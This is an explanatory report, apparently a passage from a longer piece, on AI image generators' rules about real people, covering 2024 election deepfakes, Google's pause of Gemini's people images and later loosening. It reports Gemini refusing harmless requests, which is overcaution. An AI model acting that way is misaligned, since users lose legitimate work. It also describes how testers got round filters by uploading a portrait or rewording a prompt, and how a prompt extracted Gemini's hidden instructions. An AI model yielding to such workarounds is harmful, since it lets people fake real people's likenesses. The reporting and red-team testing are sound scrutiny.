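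The study also gives some idea of what legitimate users lost. Many of the prompts described ordinary news, such as Senator Mark Kelly speaking at a party dinner, and anyone illustrating such a story with OpenAI's tool would have got a picture of a stranger. But Greene and colleagues didn't sort the prompts into harmful and harmless ones, so they can't say how many were harmless. They also examined the text of the rewritten prompts rather than the faces in the pictures.

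### What the fakes of 2024 were like

Fortune (2024) reported in September that voters had not so far faced the flood of convincing fakes that many researchers and journalists had expected before the election. It described many of the AI pictures in circulation as cartoonish and absurd, such as those of Trump riding a cat while holding an assault rifle and Harris in communist dress with a moustache. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI in political communication, likewise concludes that deceptive uses in elections around the world were more limited than researchers had expected, with several important exceptions.

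The best-known review is by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton. For Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they went through every case in a database that the magazine WIRED had compiled of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They classified a case as deceptive if somebody apparently meant to make people believe something false. Parodies, openly AI-made campaign material and chatbots' honest mistakes went into the other category. Exactly half of the cases, 39 of 78, were not deceptive. (An earlier version of the essay said that "most" were not, which the two later corrected.)

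For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for example by hiring a Photoshop expert or a voice actor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as a video of Harris slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words, were seven times as common in the US election as AI-generated content. In their view, the hard part of misinformation is getting people to see and believe it, and AI doesn't help much with that. People mostly accept false stories that fit what they already think, even if the evidence is crude.

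This is good evidence against the idea that AI transformed political deception in 2024, but it has limits. The database covers only cases that somebody noticed, and the most successful fakes may have gone unnoticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, although a similar list covering a longer period had only 133. The 78 cases also include audio and chatbots, so they aren't a sample of what image generators produce. Finally, a few hundred dollars is a small sum for a campaign but a lot for someone who wants to post a nasty picture on a whim, so a free tool allows many more people to try.

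In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 deepfakes from the US presidential race by realism and by whether they flattered or attacked their subject. Only 11.6% were realistic attacks, the kind people usually worry about. Another 10.1% were realistic and flattering, and the remaining 78.3% were unrealistic. Newer tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce realistic attacks.

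If requests to OpenAI resembled this sample, a ban on public figures blocked nearly seven unrealistic pictures for every realistic attack. Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on one's view of the unrealistic pictures. Wack and colleagues suggest that such pictures can influence people through humour and emotion without deceiving anyone. Schiff, one of the researchers on that project, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties. But cartoonists have always done this too, and a company that blocks such pictures has to justify blocking mockery as well as deception.

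These findings are only about elections. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly exclude sexual deepfakes, which they consider a real danger, so their review gives no reason to relax the rules that protect people from them.

### Did the blocks keep the harm low?

These reviews may have found few deceptive images because companies blocked them. Researchers counted the fakes that circulated while the largest chatbot was blocked from drawing the candidates, so they can't tell how many would have circulated without that restriction. Greene and colleagues provide some support for this explanation, having found that OpenAI's prompt rewriting made DALL·E 3 much less useful for political deepfakes. They also argue that the filters of popular products matter because ordinary users spread most of the misleading political content on social media, and few have the skills or hardware to adapt a downloadable model.

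The blocks may not have been the main cause, though. People who wanted a fake photograph of a candidate had other options. Midjourney's block failed half the time, StarryAI didn't have one, and Stability AI's began two weeks before the vote. If getting pictures had been the main obstacle, people would probably have used these tools to make a lot of effective fakes.

No company effectively blocked images of voting scenes, and in the February tests even ChatGPT produced them for more than half of the prompts. Anyone who wanted to claim that the election was rigged could have used them, yet neither review describes a wave of them. The two big false stories of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to two hurricanes, also spread without much help from AI, as the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact.

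OpenAI's ban probably reduced the number of pictures of candidates, given how many requests the company refused. It is much less clear whether the ban reduced the number of people deceived. Finding out would require a comparable election without the ban.

### The 2026 midterms

The closest comparison to the 2024 elections is the US midterm elections of November 2026, since OpenAI had replaced the ban with an opt-out in March 2025. The comparison is rough because the models had also become much better and politicians had grown used to them. In 2025, for example, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York used realistic deepfakes to attack his opponent, and the White House posted pictures of Trump as Superman and as a Jedi.

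By 2026 AI had become common in political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign ads, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May and at least 164 by early September, when spending on them was just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that the count reached 220 ads in October, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle.

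Some of these ads are what people had feared in 2024. PolitiFact describes a series by the group Citizens for Sanity in which a lifelike James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, appears to say that Jesus was "a radical feminist" and helped him reckon with his whiteness. The events in the ads never took place. Experts also worry that voters will start to doubt genuine footage (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*).

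So realistic AI pictures of candidates are no longer a marginal part of American campaigns. But the figures don't show that the end of OpenAI's ban caused this change. They include ads that used AI only for enhancement and ads that carried a disclaimer, and they measure spending rather than deception. Spending also averaged over $600,000 per ad, and groups with that much money could have paid for a fake in 2024 even if every consumer chatbot had refused to make one. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution still holds, but the people with the means to distribute fakes have now decided to use them.

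OpenAI had also changed its own approach to elections. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists provenance marks, a public tool for checking them, and a rule against mass-produced campaign messages, but no ban on pictures of candidates. On 20 October OpenAI added a measure against the kind of picture that the old ban had missed. When asked for a scene that shows election interference or might discourage people from voting, ChatGPT now draws a cartoon instead of a photorealistic image. This restricts the picture's subject and style, whoever is in it, and leaves room for satire.

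The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested several AI tools between February and August and repeated its image tests in October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all of the tools produced convincing false content. The results included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a fake government memo on official-looking letterhead. The memo shows how much the models had improved, since OpenAI's red teamers had found DALL·E 3 poor at forging documents in 2023. By October, ChatGPT consistently answered such prompts with cartoons.

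Ahmed is less positive about the marks and labels that companies now rely on. Most of the chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, even their own, and they still failed after a California law began to require free detection tools. Other companies had also become more lenient during the year. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) had noted in June that Google's election statement didn't discuss any safeguards against creating deceptive images.

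## Google's pause of people images in Gemini, February 2024

In February 2024, while OpenAI was blocking ChatGPT from generating images of election candidates, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from generating images of any people. The feature, then three weeks old, had drawn Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and refused requests for images of white people, causing a political row. Google's ban was broader than any of OpenAI's, but it was meant to stop faulty images. It added little protection for real people, because Google had already tried to keep them out of Gemini's images.

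### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, on 1 February, using its Imagen 2 model, according to Android Authority's *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (2024). McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that about two weeks before the pause, AI specialist Peter Gostev posted a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini reveal the instructions it sent to the image model. Gemini had been adding ethnicities that users hadn't asked for.

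The outcry began in the week of the pause. A former Google employee complained on X that requests for a Swedish or an American woman produced almost only women of colour, and right-wing accounts then tried historical subjects. In the best-known result, described by The Washington Post (2024), a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial clothes. A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Robertson reports in *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a colleague asked for a German soldier from 1943 and received a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

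Users also complained about refusals. According to the New York Times opinion column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.* (2024), Gemini would draw Lenin but not Hitler, and refused requests for groups specified as white but not for other races. An UnHerd opinion piece quotes a reply that such a request "reinforces harmful stereotypes". Both columns are hostile to Google, but Google soon admitted that Gemini had refused harmless prompts.

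It is unclear how often any of this happened, because people share the strangest pictures and the Associated Press could not verify which prompts produced the famous ones. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other ordinary subjects, and Gemini drew white people. On 21 February, Robertson asked for "the Founding Fathers" and got almost exclusively white men. Gemini was already refusing some historical requests, so Google may have been adjusting it during the row.

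That day Google apologised for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised to improve them immediately. On 22 February it paused all generation of images of people and said an improved version would follow soon. Users could still generate animals and other subjects without people, according to Android Central's *Google halts AI image generation on Gemini following backlash*.

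### The bias Google was trying to correct

Image models tend to exaggerate the patterns in their training data, which come mostly from the United States and Europe. In 2022, DALL·E produced only men when asked for a "builder" and only women when asked for a "flight attendant", according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race*. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that at least 70% of the images from both DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion showed white people. Black people made up 12.6% of American workers, but in *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) they appeared in 2% of DALL·E 2's portraits of people at work, 5% of Stable Diffusion's and 9% of Midjourney's.

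OpenAI responded in July 2022 by changing users' prompts. When a user asked for a person such as a firefighter without giving a race or gender, the system added terms such as "Black" or "female" without showing the user. OpenAI reported that users were then 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't give the rate before the change, so the rate might have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

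The correction worked best on the kind of prompt OpenAI had probably designed it for. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) found a range of skin tones in DALL·E's pictures of occupations. But pictures of Africa still emphasised poverty, and the prompt "a happy couple" still produced pictures of a man and a woman.

With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT took over this work as part of rewriting the prompt. Pictures made by early testers had shown mostly young white women, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe people more diversely when the user left their identity open. OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts matched its goals. The tuning raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting by another model raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched without the second rewriting because it made the product slower and more complicated.

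Google had a commercial reason to do something similar. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search business, wrote that Gemini had users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see people of only one ethnicity. A chatbot usually doesn't know who is asking, so varied pictures are also more likely to include one the user likes.

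### What went wrong, one prompt at a time

Raghavan published this explanation the day after the pause and named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

Robertson's request for "a US senator from the 1800s" shows how the tuning could fail. The request doesn't specify race or gender, so a rule like OpenAI's from 2022 would vary both. Google didn't confirm how it produced variety, but Ars Technica concluded in *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) that Gemini inserted terms such as "South Asian" before passing the request to the image model, which fits Gostev's finding. The model might then receive a prompt for "a Native American woman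 serving as a US senator in the 1800s".

At this point the system should have checked whether the subject already determined who could appear. The first woman senator did not serve until 1922. Without that check, Imagen 2 drew what the rewritten prompt described, and Gemini presented the results as "diverse" senators, who appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man. Comparing each picture with its rewritten prompt would not have caught the error, because the error was in the prompt.

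A user might try to correct the result by asking for "a white US senator from the 1800s". Because this prompt states a race, the diversity step should leave it unchanged. Raghavan agreed that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that image. But an overcautious Gemini might refuse the request, as users said it did for other white subjects, which would block the most obvious way around the bad tuning. Raghavan did not explain why Gemini had grown more cautious.

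Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might instead have been reordering finished pictures. Gemini could generate ten images and show the four with the darkest skin. Reordering alone doesn't explain the images of senators very well, since Imagen 2 would first have had to generate several women of colour without being prompted to. Mitchell thought both methods were poor substitutes for better training data.

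### Can a generator be both diverse and accurate?

Meta's image generator, Imagine, made similar mistakes, according to the think tank Brookings. Wan, Wu and colleagues measured such mistakes in DALL·E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They couldn't include Gemini because of the pause. They collected 756 examples of groups in historical events, requested pictures of each group with and without phrases that called for diversity, and used software to classify the faces.

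On race, DALL·E 3 scored 64.9% for correctly including or leaving out each group when the prompt did not mention diversity. Adding the diversity phrases lowered the score to between 56% and 57%. It rose to about 69% when a language model first looked up the event on Wikipedia and put the facts into the prompt. The phrases were quite blunt (one asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups"), so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary users would have had this problem. It does show that a system can check history before adding variety, and that this can make the pictures more accurate than they were without any correction.

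*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) scored both kinds of error. Precision falls when a set of pictures includes groups that don't belong, and recall falls when it leaves out groups that do. If a generator draws popes as men and women, its precision for gender is one half, because only one of the two genders shown is correct. If it draws only male farmers, its precision is perfect but its recall is one half.

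They tested nine models on 60 subjects. Nearly all had high precision and many had low recall, including Imagen 3, the successor to the model behind Gemini's pictures. Only Adobe's Firefly clearly tended towards too much diversity. The best results came from a language model that worked out which traits a subject left open and varied only those. A chatbot such as Gemini already contains a language model that could do this. However, the test was small and used another AI model, which could make mistakes, to classify the people.

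*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), which begins with the Gemini incident, demonstrates mathematically that factuality and fairness trade off against each other. If 90% of the people in a job are men, a set of pictures can't both match that share and show equal numbers of men and women. There is little reason to want equal numbers in pictures of a German soldier in 1943. But American women are a diverse group, as Robertson points out, and knowing history doesn't settle how four invented portraits of "an American woman" should represent them, so the company has to decide.

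Some techniques leave more of that decision to the user or the setting. According to McKay, Adobe used the location in a user's profile to choose ethnicities common in that region, unless the prompt specified one. This helps with a picture of a nurse, but the system would still need historical information to draw a medieval pope accurately for a user in Lagos. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a method that steers pictures towards a chosen mix of skin tones. Without it, the models tested still drew mostly darker-skinned people for "a person suspected of crime", so the bias that Google had tried to correct remained two years later.

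### A wider ban that protected nobody's likeness

Gemini's users could not freely generate images of real people even before the pause. At launch, Google's *Bard's latest updates* described filters "designed to avoid the generation of images of named people". Raghavan also said Google had tuned Gemini to avoid depicting real people, as well as creating violent or sexually explicit images. These measures weren't perfect, as some of Robertson's images of the Founding Fathers vaguely resembled Thomas Jefferson and others. But Google didn't cite any failure of these measures as a reason for the pause.

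A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had changed its Designer tool because people were using it to make sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift and other celebrities. By contrast, most of the people in Gemini's pictures did not exist. The pictures could still do some harm, since a student might believe them, and Robertson argues that the images of senators erased a real history of race and gender discrimination. But Google could remove that harm by repairing the model.

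Most of the images that the pause blocked were therefore harmless, such as a teacher's picture of an imaginary nurse or a designer's picture of a crowd at a bus stop. Google could, at least in principle, have taken narrower measures. On Wednesday, Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, had written that Google would adjust it for historical subjects and keep the variety for open-ended prompts such as a person walking a dog. Ars Technica similarly suggested an instruction not to add diversity when a prompt involves history.

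That would have fixed the images of the Founding Fathers but probably not everything else. The complaints about Swedish women weren't about history, and Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) mentions images of gay couples in response to requests for straight ones. It wouldn't have stopped the refusals either. Google could also have stopped varying the people in images altogether, but the original bias might then have returned and caused another scandal. Google could ban images of people quickly, without knowing which prompts would fail. It promised "extensive testing" before lifting the ban.

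### Pressure before and after the decision

Before the pause, the pressure on Google came mainly from social media and the press. Elon Musk, who owned X and had his own AI company, accused Google of "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". The New York Post put one of the pictures on its front page, and House Republicans shared the paper's post with the caption "Joe Biden's America". Some critics were less hostile to Google's aims. One person who posted the pictures of German soldiers said it was good to show diversity in certain cases and complained only that Gemini did it without nuance.

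Much of the political and financial pressure came after the pause. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported on 24 February that Indian minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar was concerned that Gemini might have broken India's IT laws. Fox Business, using Dow Jones data, reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had lost $96.9 billion in market value by the following week. Alphabet's shares had fallen 5.4% since the pause, while the S&P 500 had fallen 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.6%.

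This fall came after Google paused the feature, so it cannot explain the pause, though it may have made Google more careful about switching the feature back on. The pictures also may not account for all of the fall. By then people were also sharing Gemini's text answers, including one in which Gemini declined to say whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm, and investors may have worried about Google's AI work in general.

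Google's managers acknowledged faults in the product. On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that a "well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly", quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024). The next day Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent staff a memo, which Albergotti (2024) published in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's text and image responses had offended users and shown bias. He promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more red teaming, and reported "a substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts", but gave no figures.

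"We definitely messed up on the image generation," said Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, in a video quoted by Fortune (2024). He blamed mostly a lack of thorough testing. The admission is damaging because a tester could have found the problem by asking for a Viking or a pope. The statistician Nate Silver called such requests "the base case, not an edge case". Google had been more cautious in 2022, when its researchers decided against a public demo of the first Imagen, partly because of social bias, but competition had grown since then.

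In June, three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance, demanded an explanation from Google in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) and asked whether it had known of the problems before the launch. They said they appreciated its swift response to the faulty images but complained that it had made no public statement about the text answers.

### Repairing a defect or ending a scandal?

Google presented the pause as a response to a defect. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to make inaccurate pictures or refuse to depict any particular group, so it turned the feature off until it could fix both problems. Albergotti also saw a "fixable, technical problem" in the safeguards around the model and didn't believe that anyone at Google had intended Gemini to depict the pope as a woman. The senators' approval of the quick response fits this view. Silver wanted Google to shut Gemini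 down entirely, although he was reacting to its text answers.

The opposing view is that Google over-corrected to make the scandal go away. Casey Newton came closest to this view in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, which argued that companies were undermining trust in their chatbots by trying to avoid bad publicity. Google had tried to dodge one public-relations problem and created another. Newton wanted companies to loosen some restrictions, be open about their models' biases, and let users take more responsibility for what they asked for. Newton was criticizing chatbot restrictions in general and did not say that the pause itself was too broad.

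Ben Thompson of Stratechery also accused Google of being afraid of criticism, but he was referring to how it had tuned Gemini, not to the pause. He called for removing the people responsible, possibly including Pichai. Mitchell, writing in Time, blamed a "one size fits all" approach. Mitchell argued that Google had foreseen objections to too many white faces but hadn't fully considered other uses, such as requests for historical scenes.

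The timing gives some support to the over-correction view. On Wednesday Google planned to adjust historical pictures but defended variety in pictures of ordinary scenes, such as people walking dogs. On Thursday it stopped generating those ordinary pictures of people too, after a day of growing publicity and without announcing any new finding about them. On the other hand, Google had just learned that its testing had missed obvious failures, and it had no good reason to trust an overnight fix. It published no error rate that would let outsiders judge how many ordinary requests were going wrong.

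A short pause is easy to defend on these facts, and Google expected one. Hassabis said that images of people would return in the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024). They began to return only in August. On the day of the pause, Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, had told Newton that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, which Google's staff had probably not had the resources to do properly in the time available.

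## How Google brought people back to Gemini, and its later rules on real people

On 28 August 2024 Google announced that Gemini would start generating images of people again, using its new image model, Imagen 3. At first only paying users writing in English got the feature, and Google still ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people. By October 2025 Gemini was producing realistic images of Donald Trump and Taylor Swift on request. Outside testers noticed this second change, which Google doesn't seem to have announced.

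### A return in stages

In its August announcement, *New in Gemini*, Google promised Imagen 3 to all Gemini users, in all languages, over the following days. But it limited images of people to an "early access version" for subscribers to its Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans.

Google also said Gemini would still not generate "photorealistic, identifiable individuals", minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Read literally, the rule on identifiable individuals allowed a cartoon of the president, and it protected private people as well as famous ones. Journalists simplified this rule in different ways. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini can finally make images again* said Gemini wouldn't make images of real people, while PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator Is Coming to Gemini* mentioned only public figures. The rule on minors was stricter because it covered even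 invented children, so a teacher couldn't illustrate a story about a school trip with pictures of the pupils.

Google had paused Gemini's images of people because they were inaccurate and because Gemini refused harmless requests. None of these exclusions addressed those problems. Google had tried to keep real people out of Gemini's images from the start, and its protection of their likenesses was roughly the same after the pause ended.

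Google probably began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August and finished in October, though the exact dates are unclear. PetaPixel wrote the day after the announcement that paying users already had the feature, but Google's *Release Notes* for the Gemini app list it under 9 October for Advanced subscribers and 21 October for business customers, in both cases "starting in English". PetaPixel also expected free users to get the feature within days. They got Imagen 3 but could not use it to generate people, and Tom's Guide reported that adding this ability cost $19 a month.

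Free users began to regain the ability to generate images of people in late February 2025, a year after the pause. Li reports in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that users noticed the feature working on some free accounts in US English. Until then, free users who asked for an image of a person saw a message saying that the feature was available only with Gemini Advanced and inviting them to subscribe. Starting with subscribers limited the number of images while Google looked for mistakes, but it also gave people a reason to pay. Google's release notes don't mention the extension to free users or give a date for other languages.

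### Which improvements Google measured

Google said it had made "technical improvements to the product", improved its evaluation sets (the prompts it uses for testing), carried out red teaming and adopted "clear product principles". It named one principle, that users stay in control and can ask Gemini to change a picture they don't like. It also mentioned SynthID watermarks, although Imagen 2 had already used them. Google didn't explain the technical improvements or give any figures in the announcement.

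*Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report by Google's Imagen 3 Team, gives figures from two experiments on how the model depicts people when the prompt doesn't specify their appearance. One used generic prompts for people, and the other used 140 professions, with 100 images of each. Software classified the people by apparent gender, age and skin tone, with skin tone rated from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

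| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompts: people with skin tones 1 to 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Generic prompts: people who looked male | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| Generic prompts that produced only one apparent gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Professions: people with skin tones 1 to 3 | 71% | 59% |
| Professions: people with skin tones 9 and 10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Professions: people who looked female | 30% | 36% |
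| Professions: share of those women who looked under 35 | 94% | 86% |

Imagen 3 still favoured light skin, men and young women, but less than Imagen 2 did. The biggest improvement was a drop in the share of prompts that produced only men or only women. However, these figures all measure the bias Google had been trying to correct when Gemini drew its diverse popes. A model that drew every pope as a man would be accurate but would score worse on a measure that rewards variety.

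Imagen 2 on its own gave about 70% of people light skin, which also supports the theory that Gemini's handling of prompts, not the image model, caused the trouble in February. But if the fault was in Gemini's rewriting of prompts, tests of Imagen 3 alone can't show that Google had fixed it. The team notes that products built on Imagen 3 may perform differently and that Google evaluates them separately, but it gives no results for Gemini.

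The Imagen 3 team checked for the mistakes that had embarrassed Google by looking for pictures that didn't match a group named in the prompt or implied by a historical subject. It concluded that the model "matched user expected behavior", but doesn't say how many prompts it tried or how many failed. Its red teamers also looked for historical inaccuracies, but the team doesn't report what they found. The team says Imagen 3 had fewer violations of Google's content safety policies in total than Imagen 2, but again gives no figures.

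The second fault Google admitted in February was that the model refused harmless prompts. The team acknowledges that a model that refused everything would break no rules but be useless, yet it doesn't publish a refusal rate. Google therefore published figures on the bias that its February correction was meant to fix, but not on the two faults that led to the pause.

The best outside evidence on historical accuracy came later, when Friedrich and colleagues tested Imagen 3 and found that it rarely added groups that didn't belong in a picture. That is encouraging, but they too tested the image model and not the chatbot.

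### Six months instead of a few weeks

Four days after the pause, Demis Hassabis said he hoped to bring the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Google announced its return 26 weeks later, when most people still couldn't use it.

Google didn't explain the delay. It may have found the repair harder than Hassabis expected, as Dave Willner had predicted on the day of the pause. It may also have decided to wait for Imagen 3, which it had unveiled in May, rather than repair a system built on a model it was about to replace. A second scandal would have been much worse than the first, so Google had little reason to hurry.

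When the feature returned, Quartz contrasted the launch with Google's statements from February but relied on the company's own account of what had improved. PetaPixel tried the new model and thought it rivalled Midjourney and DALL·E, giving as an example a photorealistic picture of a red-haired photographer in a leather jacket. It reminded readers of the Vikings, popes and Founding Fathers but didn't report asking for them again. Repeating those prompts a few dozen times would have been an easy way to check Google's main claim.

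### An uploaded portrait gets past the rule

Google let developers try image generation built into its Gemini 2.0 Flash model in March 2025, and in May it added Imagen 4 to the Gemini app. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes the model as "similar to or better than" Imagen 3 in safety tests during development. In its release notes, Google mentioned no new rule on real people with either model.

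The bigger change for real people came on 26 August 2025, with a model Google nicknamed Nano Banana. Users could upload several photos and blend them into a new scene. Google advertised that Gemini now did "a better job of keeping your look consistent" when someone uploaded a selfie, which suggests that selfie editing was already possible but hadn't worked very well. People took to it quickly. According to heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*, users uploaded photos in large numbers to turn themselves into miniature figures.

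Users want accurate likenesses of themselves, but the same accuracy makes fakes of other people more convincing. In early September, a reviewer tested Gemini for Digital Camera World's *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo*. When she used only a text prompt to ask for a photo of Donald Trump, Gemini replied that it couldn't create images of recognisable people, including public figures. But when she uploaded Trump's official portrait and asked Gemini to "reimagine this person", it quickly produced a recognisable image of him.

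She told Google, which had not replied by the time she published. The next day the same request no longer worked. Google may have fixed the problem, or she may have been lucky the first time. After several more attempts, she asked for "someone who looks similar to this person" and got a picture that could still pass for Trump. One reviewer's test with one politician can't show how often the filter failed, but it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that filters on image editors depend more on the wording of an instruction than on the uploaded picture.

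A filter is unlikely to recognise the face of a user's colleague or former partner, and Google's safeguard for such people was a rule for users. On its help page *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, Google tells users not to violate other people's privacy rights, but it doesn't describe any step for the person in a photo to confirm that they agree.

### Gemini starts drawing public figures

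About a month after the Trump experiment, Gemini would make a realistic image of a politician if the prompt simply named them. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), published on 9 October, reports that Gemini made realistic images of Trump, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo, although it had until recently been among the most restrictive systems in the centre's tests.

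The Tow Center linked the change to a release of Google's image generator that month, but wrote only that Google "seems to have shifted its policy". Google's release notes for the Gemini app have no entries between 25 September and 18 November 2025, and no entry up to July 2026 mentions public figures. The Digital Camera World test and the CJR article place the change between early September and 9 October.

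CJR doesn't report how many of the 15 people Gemini would draw, so Gemini can't be ranked exactly among the six. ChatGPT allowed about half of them, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed all of them. The test shows that Gemini no longer refused to draw public figures as a class. But a protest is a fairly mild scene, so the test doesn't show whether Gemini would draw a public figure taking a bribe, for example.

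Google gave no reason for allowing these images, but several are plausible. OpenAI had dropped its own ban in March, and CJR argues that politicians who post AI videos of themselves make it easier for companies to relax their rules. The photo editor may also have weakened the case for refusing prompts that name real people. If a user can upload a president's portrait and get a convincing fake, refusing to draw the president by name mainly hinders people who don't think to upload a picture. Google could instead have checked uploads more strictly, as it may have tried to do in September.

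### Thirty false claims

Google released a more realistic model, Nano Banana Pro, on 20 November 2025. PetaPixel's *Google's Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) found few safeguards against recreating someone's likeness and noted that anyone could generate up to two images a day for free.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, then ran a more systematic test, described in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025). NewsGuard's analysts picked 30 false claims that had spread in October and November and that a picture could plausibly support, five each on health, American politics, European politics, the Middle East, global brands and Russian influence operations. They turned each claim into a short prompt and gave it to Nano Banana Pro.

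The model produced a convincing image for all 30 claims at the first attempt, including nine that involved public figures. One image showed the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., at a podium in a fake news report, supposedly linking autism to the use of Tylenol during circumcisions. Another showed a fake Russian passport for the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

In three cases the model added believable details that the analysts hadn't asked for. A prompt for an MSNBC broadcast about a threat to two commentators produced a screenshot showing Nicolle Wallace, a real presenter the prompt didn't mention. A prompt about the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel didn't name its chief executive, but the image included a social media handle made from her name. A filter that looks only for names in the prompt would miss both women.

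At the 95% confidence level, the results are consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 28% for the nine prompts about public figures and up to about 10% for all 30 prompts. The analysts chose claims that suited pictures and didn't run the same prompts on other generators, so the test can't rank Google against its competitors. But it does show that Gemini didn't reliably block deceptive pictures of politicians.

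The old ban on identifiable people would have covered only a minority of these images. Most of the prompts involved no public figure, such as those for a picture of people tampering with a ballot drop box in Arizona or a graph suggesting that measles protects against cancer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had found the same gap in ChatGPT's safeguards in 2024.

Google's terms forbid users to deceive people about democratic processes or health, but the rule evidently wasn't enforced when the prompt stated the false claim openly. When NewsGuard asked Google for comment, the company asked to see the images but didn't comment on the samples it received. Each image carried a visible watermark and an invisible one, SynthID. Chomnalez and Rubinson found that users could easily crop out the visible watermark, which Google later dropped. Later tests gave mixed results on how well SynthID survives.

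A few weeks after NewsGuard's test, Android Central's *Google's Nano Banana Pro hits key milestone* called Gemini's image safeguards potentially "the gold standard". It was comparing Gemini with Grok, which users had been asking to edit images of other people without their consent. This judgement is compatible with NewsGuard's, since a system can be good at refusing to undress people and bad at refusing to attribute false statements to politicians. Falsehood, unlike nudity, usually isn't visible in the finished picture. Android Central was giving an opinion, though, and Grok is a weak standard for comparison.

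### From selfies to family albums

Google's 2026 models and features made it even easier to use real faces. Nano Banana 2, released in February, can keep a person's appearance consistent across several images. Google's help page recommends the model to users who want to see themselves with different hairstyles, in different scenes or in memes. DALL·E 2 users had asked for much the same thing in 2022.

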